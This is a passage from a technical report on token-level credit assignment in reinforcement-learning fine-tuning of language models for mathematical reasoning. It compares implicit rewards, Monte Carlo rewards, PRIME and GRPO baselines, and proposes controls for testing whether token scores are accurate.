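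Disagreement between repeated runs matters more when researchers treat one result as exact. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced each token in a correct solution with the policy's second choice and let the policy finish once, always taking the most likely next token. If the answer became wrong, they labelled the original token as pivotal. Across 500 solutions, scores based on masking or gradients found more of these tokens than entropy did. The labels involve no random sampling, but they may still vary between runs. In Matteson's greedy test, identical repeats disagreed at 13.8% of the places counted, and re-feeding disagreed at 40.2%.

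Choosing tokens by a cutoff also amplifies small errors. Matteson kept only tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main Qwen test, 68% of the tokens selected by either resuming or re-feeding were selected by both, compared with 84% for two identical passes.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test should sample continuations from the policy whose chances of success the score describes. For a DPO log-ratio, that policy is the trained model, and the result should include the KL penalty as well as the reward.

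The test should then compare candidates that follow the same prefix, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did when they had value heads rank five possible next steps. Experimenters should choose the prefixes and candidates before anyone sees the results, and include ordinary positions as well as those where the policy is uncertain. If they use some continuations to identify important tokens, they need new ones to measure the effects. The score should also outperform simple baselines, such as a random ranking and the policy's own token probabilities. Otherwise, a score that only reflects the policy's confidence could pass.

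It takes dozens or hundreds of continuations from one prefix to show that a particular token did harm, but very few per prefix to show that a score is right on average, provided there are many prefixes. For example, researchers could cut off 10,000 solutions to different problems, take the five most likely next tokens at each cut, and finish each solution once from the highest-scored token and once from the lowest-scored. The standard error of the average difference in accuracy would be at most about 0.7 percentage points, so an average benefit of 2 points would be detectable. This takes 20,000 continuations, fewer than Zhang used for 172 turns.

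That design can't identify which individual scores are wrong. To do that, researchers would need to use a smaller set of prefixes, sample hundreds of continuations per candidate, and repeat the measurement with a different seed. The agreement between the two measurements would show how closely even perfect scores could match the measured values.

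## If training on the scores helps, are the scores right?

Replaying a model from thousands of prefixes takes a lot of computation, so most papers on token scores instead compare a policy trained with the scores to one trained without them. If the first policy solves more problems, they take this as evidence that the scores identify good and bad tokens. The improvement shows that something in the training set-up helped, but the cause may have nothing to do with which tokens got the credit.

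### Scores that cancel out on average

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO multiply the gradient of each chosen token's log-probability by a number, the token's credit. Suppose the credit is the final reward minus a *baseline* $b$ that depends only on the prefix. The baseline's average contribution to the update at that prefix is

$$b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

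where the sums run over every possible next token $a$. The baseline can come outside the sum because it doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses, and the rest is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A baseline can therefore be completely wrong without changing the average update.

In the earlier arithmetic example, the policy has to compute 17 × 6. Two times in three it writes 102, and then it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes 112 and succeeds 5% of the time. Suppose a single parameter controls this choice. Raising it increases the log-probability of 102 at a rate of 1/3 and lowers that of 112 at a rate of 2/3.

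| Baseline | Average credit for 102 | Average credit for 112 | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.189 |
| 0.62 (the true prefix value) | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.189 |
| −5 | 5.90 | 5.05 | 0.189 |

In the last row, training still moves towards 102 at the same average rate, even though the wrong number gets a high credit of 5.05. But training is noisier with a baseline of −5, because individual updates are large and mostly cancel out. A baseline near the true value keeps them small. A good baseline can therefore speed up training without distinguishing one next token from another. This is how the value heads Kazemnejad and colleagues tested could help in PPO while ranking next steps little better than chance.

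The same argument applies to some methods that use a score for every token. Many of them give token $k$ the sum of the scores from that token to the end of the response. If $q_k$ is the sum of the scores up to token $k$, then

$$s_k+s_{k+1}+\dots+s_n=q_n-q_{k-1}.$$

$q_{k-1}$ is fixed before the policy chooses token $k$, so it acts as a baseline. The average update is the same as if every token received the whole response's score, $q_n$. Moving part of the score from one token to another changes only the noise in the update, provided each score depends only on the text up to its token. This is potential-based shaping again, expressed in terms of the gradient. Clipping and normalisation can break the equality, and it doesn't hold for methods that use $s_k$ alone. But when a method adds up the scores in this way, a better policy is poor evidence that the reward model divided the total correctly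 among the tokens.

### Other reasons for a better policy

Much of the recent evidence comes from *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which needs no value head. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response $g$ the same credit,

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, the credit is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Adding token scores produces an update even for these groups, so the policy may move further on the same number of prompts, much as it can with a higher learning rate. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of ordinary GRPO by 1.9 percentage points on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but lowered it by about 3 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter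 Qwen2.5 model. A comparison with a baseline whose learning rate wasn't tuned could therefore show a gain or loss of this size whether or not the scores are any good.

Token scores can also act as a regulariser. Implicit rewards favour text to which the reward model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so training on them pulls the policy towards patterns in the reward model's output. Some of those patterns, such as a familiar format, could improve test results even if the token scores don't measure the quality of the reasoning.

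The improvement could also come from shorter responses. Singh and colleagues limited responses to 380 tokens in their main experiments, and 73% of the untrained model's attempts ran past the limit. Training on a score that merely favoured short answers would probably have raised accuracy.

Finally, token scores often require extra computation to sample continuations or train a second model. That computation could instead have gone into longer training for the policy that doesn't use scores.

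Some earlier results point to causes like these. On dialogue, Chan and colleagues got most of their gain by splitting the reward equally among all tokens, and P2T trained a worse policy when it kept the signs of its token scores.

### PRIME and reinforced token optimisation

The best-known method that trains on implicit token scores is PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025). As Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of post-training methods, PRIME trains an implicit reward model alongside the policy. After each batch of responses, it updates the reward model with a cross-entropy loss on the final-answer labels. It then adds the returns from the token scores to the outcome rewards, using the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline.

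In their main comparison, Cui and colleagues report that PRIME learns faster and produces a more accurate policy than the same kind of training on outcome rewards alone. PRIME also needs no step labels. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the implicit reward model that PRIME uses, found that adding step labels made from sampled continuations didn't improve the model further.

These are real advantages, but PRIME uses returns, so the cancellation argument applies to it, at least approximately. The gain could come from lower noise or from the reward model's score for the whole response, which is more finely graded than right or wrong. Neither would require individual token scores to be right.

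The survey also describes a rival method, PURE, that avoids adding up rewards over later steps. Its developers argue that adding up rewards also adds up their errors, and that the policy can learn to exploit steps with mistakenly high rewards.

Reinforced token optimisation, from *DPO Meets PPO* by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2025), takes a similar approach to learning from human preferences. It trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's log-ratio at each token as a reward for PPO. The paper reports better results than ordinary PPO, which gets the reward model's score only at the end of the response. But PPO's value head also learns from these rewards, and frequent rewards may be easier to learn from than a single one at the end. Separating this effect from correct credit would require a comparison with equally frequent rewards on the wrong tokens.

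### Better prefix values and better policies

Gao and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they trained policies with several kinds of score. They started from four fine-tuned models, sampled four responses per prompt, and added each reward model's token credits to GRPO's usual credit. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems, with eight attempts per problem. The PRIME results come from their own rerun of that method.

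| Base model | Before RL | Verifier reward only | With DPO scores | With implicit process scores | With IPVRM's prefix-value scores | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | not reported | 36.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | not reported | 9.9 | 9.2 |

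On the smallest Qwen model, training with DPO scores or implicit process scores produced policies slightly worse than training without token scores, while training with IPVRM scores produced a policy 1.8 points better. The three kinds of score ranked in the same order at finding errors on ProcessBench. This is some of the best evidence that better scores lead to better training, because the policy algorithm is nearly the same in each case.

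There are two reasons for caution. First, PRIME and the method in the "implicit process scores" column use the same kind of reward model, yet one finished 0.7 points above the verifier-only policy and the other 1.2 points below it. So how a method uses the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Second, on the Llama models, IPVRM beat the verifier alone by at most 0.5 points.

A further experiment on the smallest Qwen model suggests that much of IPVRM's gain came from how it was updated. DistRL, a more elaborate policy algorithm, reached 14.7 with the implicit process model and 15.4 with IPVRM. Balancing the right and wrong answers in the reward model's updates during training raised the result to 16.7. Without this balancing, the reward model's accuracy on Llama 1B quickly fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. DistRL's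 result on the small Qwen model also fell from 16.7 to 15.2 when the reference model in the log-ratio was the original fine-tuned model instead of the policy that wrote the current batch.

The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments on a Qwen3 model of the same size, the difference between two paired training runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The models and test sets differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a lead of 1.8 points from one pair of runs could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because IPVRM led on all four models.

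DistRL relies on one-step scores, so the cancellation argument doesn't cover it. Besides training on the sampled tokens, it raises or lowers the probability of other likely next tokens according to the change in IPVRM's score. It considers only tokens with a probability of at least 10%, or about 1.3 candidates per position. Although these same one-step scores barely correlated with the results of continuations, DistRL beat GRPO with IPVRM by 0.1 to 1.4 points on the four models.

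Gao and colleagues explain this by saying the scores are a local signal that steers the policy towards text the reward model prefers. During training, DistRL's responses did score higher with the reward model than GRPO's, and 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more of them were correct. A tiny correlation at each token could add up to a useful signal over millions of tokens. But the same result could come from a general preference for the style of successful solutions.

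### A well-aligned score that didn't help

Singh and colleagues started instead with scores that should be close to right. They cut each response at five fixed places and sampled several continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success. They scored each of the six segments by the change in that estimate from its start to its end, and call this score a *Monte Carlo reward*.

Before looking at training results, they tested whether the reward's updates pointed in a useful direction. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, so it can only reweight whole responses. They took the Monte Carlo reward's update and removed everything such reweighting could achieve, leaving the part that depends on differences between tokens. They did the same to a reference gradient estimated from separate continuations. The cosine between the two remainders is 1 if they point in the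 same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The Monte Carlo reward's cosine with the reference averaged 0.84 over four measurements, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. The reference comes from the same method with new samples, so the 0.84 partly measures the method's consistency across samples. In a different set of measurements, the Monte Carlo reward scored 0.95 but shared some continuations with the reference. In that set, shuffling its scores among the segments of each response gave an average of −0.01, as did a log-ratio "in the style of PRIME". The shuffled result shows that a high cosine isn't automatic.

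The log-ratio result doesn't show that PRIME's scores are uninformative. According to the paper's appendix, the ratio compares the current policy with the initial policy, while PRIME compares a separately trained reward model with the initial policy. Rewarding a policy for its own log-ratio reinforces whatever it has already started to do more often. In three training runs, this left the policy 31 points less accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

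This log-ratio is closer to the progress advantage that Oh and colleagues compute from released models. Their theory assumes an optimal policy, but the policies in this gradient test had trained for at most 12 steps, so the test provides little evidence about fully trained models.

The next experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 32 steps. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy by 5.6 points. Adding the Monte Carlo reward at any of three low weights gave the same result to within 3 points over 14 pairs of runs. At the highest weight, final accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO.

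In two high-weight runs that Singh and colleagues followed closely, the cosine stayed at 0.97 or above, so the reward still pointed in the right direction. Yet in one of them, accuracy on a fixed set of problems fell from 25% to 12%. The policy also became more random and drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as a low-weight policy did. This could be over-optimisation, in which the policy is optimised too hard against an imperfect estimate, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

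They also trained policies on the shuffled scores. At the second-highest weight, with all other settings the same, policies trained on the unshuffled scores did 7.4 points worse over five seeds than those trained on the shuffled ones. So placement clearly mattered, but here the original placement produced the worse policy. At low weight, the shuffled scores looked slightly worse than the unshuffled ones, but five runs were too few to be sure.

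### What accurate scores cost

These runs compare policies after the same number of updates, which ignores the compute used to generate the continuations. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second, larger set of experiments in which every method generated the same number of tokens, and they also compared results at equal training time. The second set includes 1,668 runs on six models, some of which tested ways to choose training prompts. They used a lower learning rate and measured accuracy on sampled answers.

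With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens. Training with the Monte Carlo reward completed only about 50 updates before its budget ran out, compared with almost 600 for ordinary GRPO. The table shows differences from ordinary GRPO on the Qwen2.5 model, in percentage points. The Monte Carlo rows come from 12 pairs of runs and the critic rows from 24.

| Source of the extra credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
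|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, baseline only | +0.7 | −0.7 |

(In an earlier set of five pairs, the deficit in the first cell was 14.3 points.) The gap is smaller at equal training time because generating a token takes less time than training on one. After equal numbers of updates, all three Monte Carlo rewards were ahead by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Accurate credit probably makes each update slightly better, but on this budget, making more updates helped far more.

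The equal-time comparison stops when the faster run has used up its tokens, so it could miss a late recovery by the slower run. Another study raised the length limit to 768 tokens and gave every method as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed to use its budget. With four continuations per cut, the Monte Carlo reward was still 3.3 points behind. With one continuation, it was 1.1 points behind, which could be chance. A version modelled on VinePPO also trailed by 1.1 points.

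That last result doesn't overturn the original VinePPO paper, in which the method outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task, while Singh and colleagues used fixed cuts, four continuations and a different training recipe. Singh and colleagues' equal-compute comparisons also covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the trade-off could differ for larger models or longer solutions.

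The learned critic in the table doesn't use continuations. It is a *ridge regression*, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal states. Singh and colleagues refit it at every training step on earlier responses. Before training began, its squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always predicting the average, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in prefix values. Estimates from four continuations per cut were far more accurate, with an error of 0.010, but they produced a far worse policy for the same compute.

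They used the critic in two ways. One gave each segment the change in predicted value, which is a token score in this report's sense. The other subtracted the value at the start of the segment from the final reward, which makes the prediction a pure baseline. The baseline version finished 1.1 points ahead of the value-change version (95% interval 0.5 to 1.7). So the same predictions gave a better policy when they were not used to assign credit to particular segments. But the lead over ordinary GRPO appeared only at the final measurement, and it disappeared at equal training time because fitting the critic made training 23% to 24% longer.

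Singh and colleagues used a gradient test to estimate how much progress each reward's updates should make per generated token, allowing for noise. The test would have picked the wrong version, because it rated the value-change critic 1.36 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO and the baseline version 1.15 times. It ranked the three Monte Carlo rewards correctly, but it overestimated the accuracy of all five methods by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

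The sharpest contrast comes from a small pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained on step labels. The model is good at finding errors on ProcessBench, but when Singh and colleagues trained policies on its step scores, the policies stopped putting their final answers in the required box and accuracy fell to about 4%, compared with 41% for ordinary GRPO. Adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the same model only as a baseline, accuracy was within about 2 points of ordinary GRPO. The pilot had three seeds, so it can detect only large effects, such as this collapse.

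Better results from training on token scores therefore don't mean the scores are accurate, and even accurate scores may not help enough to justify the compute they require. None of the matched-compute runs used a separately trained implicit reward model like PRIME's, which needs no continuations and might justify its compute.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

A convincing experiment would compare the real scores with several alternatives, using the same prompts and starting model:

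| Training run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the credits among the tokens of each response | The size of the credits matters, but not where they fall |
| Give every token the response's average credit | The score for the whole response is enough |
| Use the same model's prefix values only as a baseline | Lower noise is enough |
| Train on the verifier alone, with a tuned learning rate and equal compute | Larger updates or more computation are enough |
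| Use credits from many continuations, ignoring the cost | Even nearly correct credits wouldn't help this policy |

If the nearly correct credits in the last run don't improve the policy, a learned score could also fail to improve it and still be accurate.

If a method adds up token scores to get its credits, researchers should shuffle the finished credits, not the scores. Otherwise, in a response of $n$ tokens, token $k$ would get on average a fraction $(n-k+1)/n$ of the total score, so early tokens would get more than late ones. Singh and colleagues also warn that shuffling preserves the size of the credits but not the size of the resulting update. Researchers should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each version and report how far each policy drifts from the starting model.

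Even if training on the scores clearly worked better than training on shuffled credits, that wouldn't prove the scores are right. They might only give more credit to important kinds of token, such as the numbers in a calculation, without distinguishing right numbers from wrong ones. A stricter control would swap credits only between similar tokens at similar positions, such as two nearby numbers. If the real scores still produced a better policy, they would have to contain information about individual tokens. Comparing the scores with continuations would then show whether that information reflects each token's effect on the answer.

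These comparisons need more runs than most papers report. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80% probability takes about 20 pairs. Results from fewer runs can mislead. In an early result from Singh and colleagues, a method for choosing prompts produced a statistically significant gain of 1.0 point on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over six seeds, but the gain was zero over 18 new seeds.
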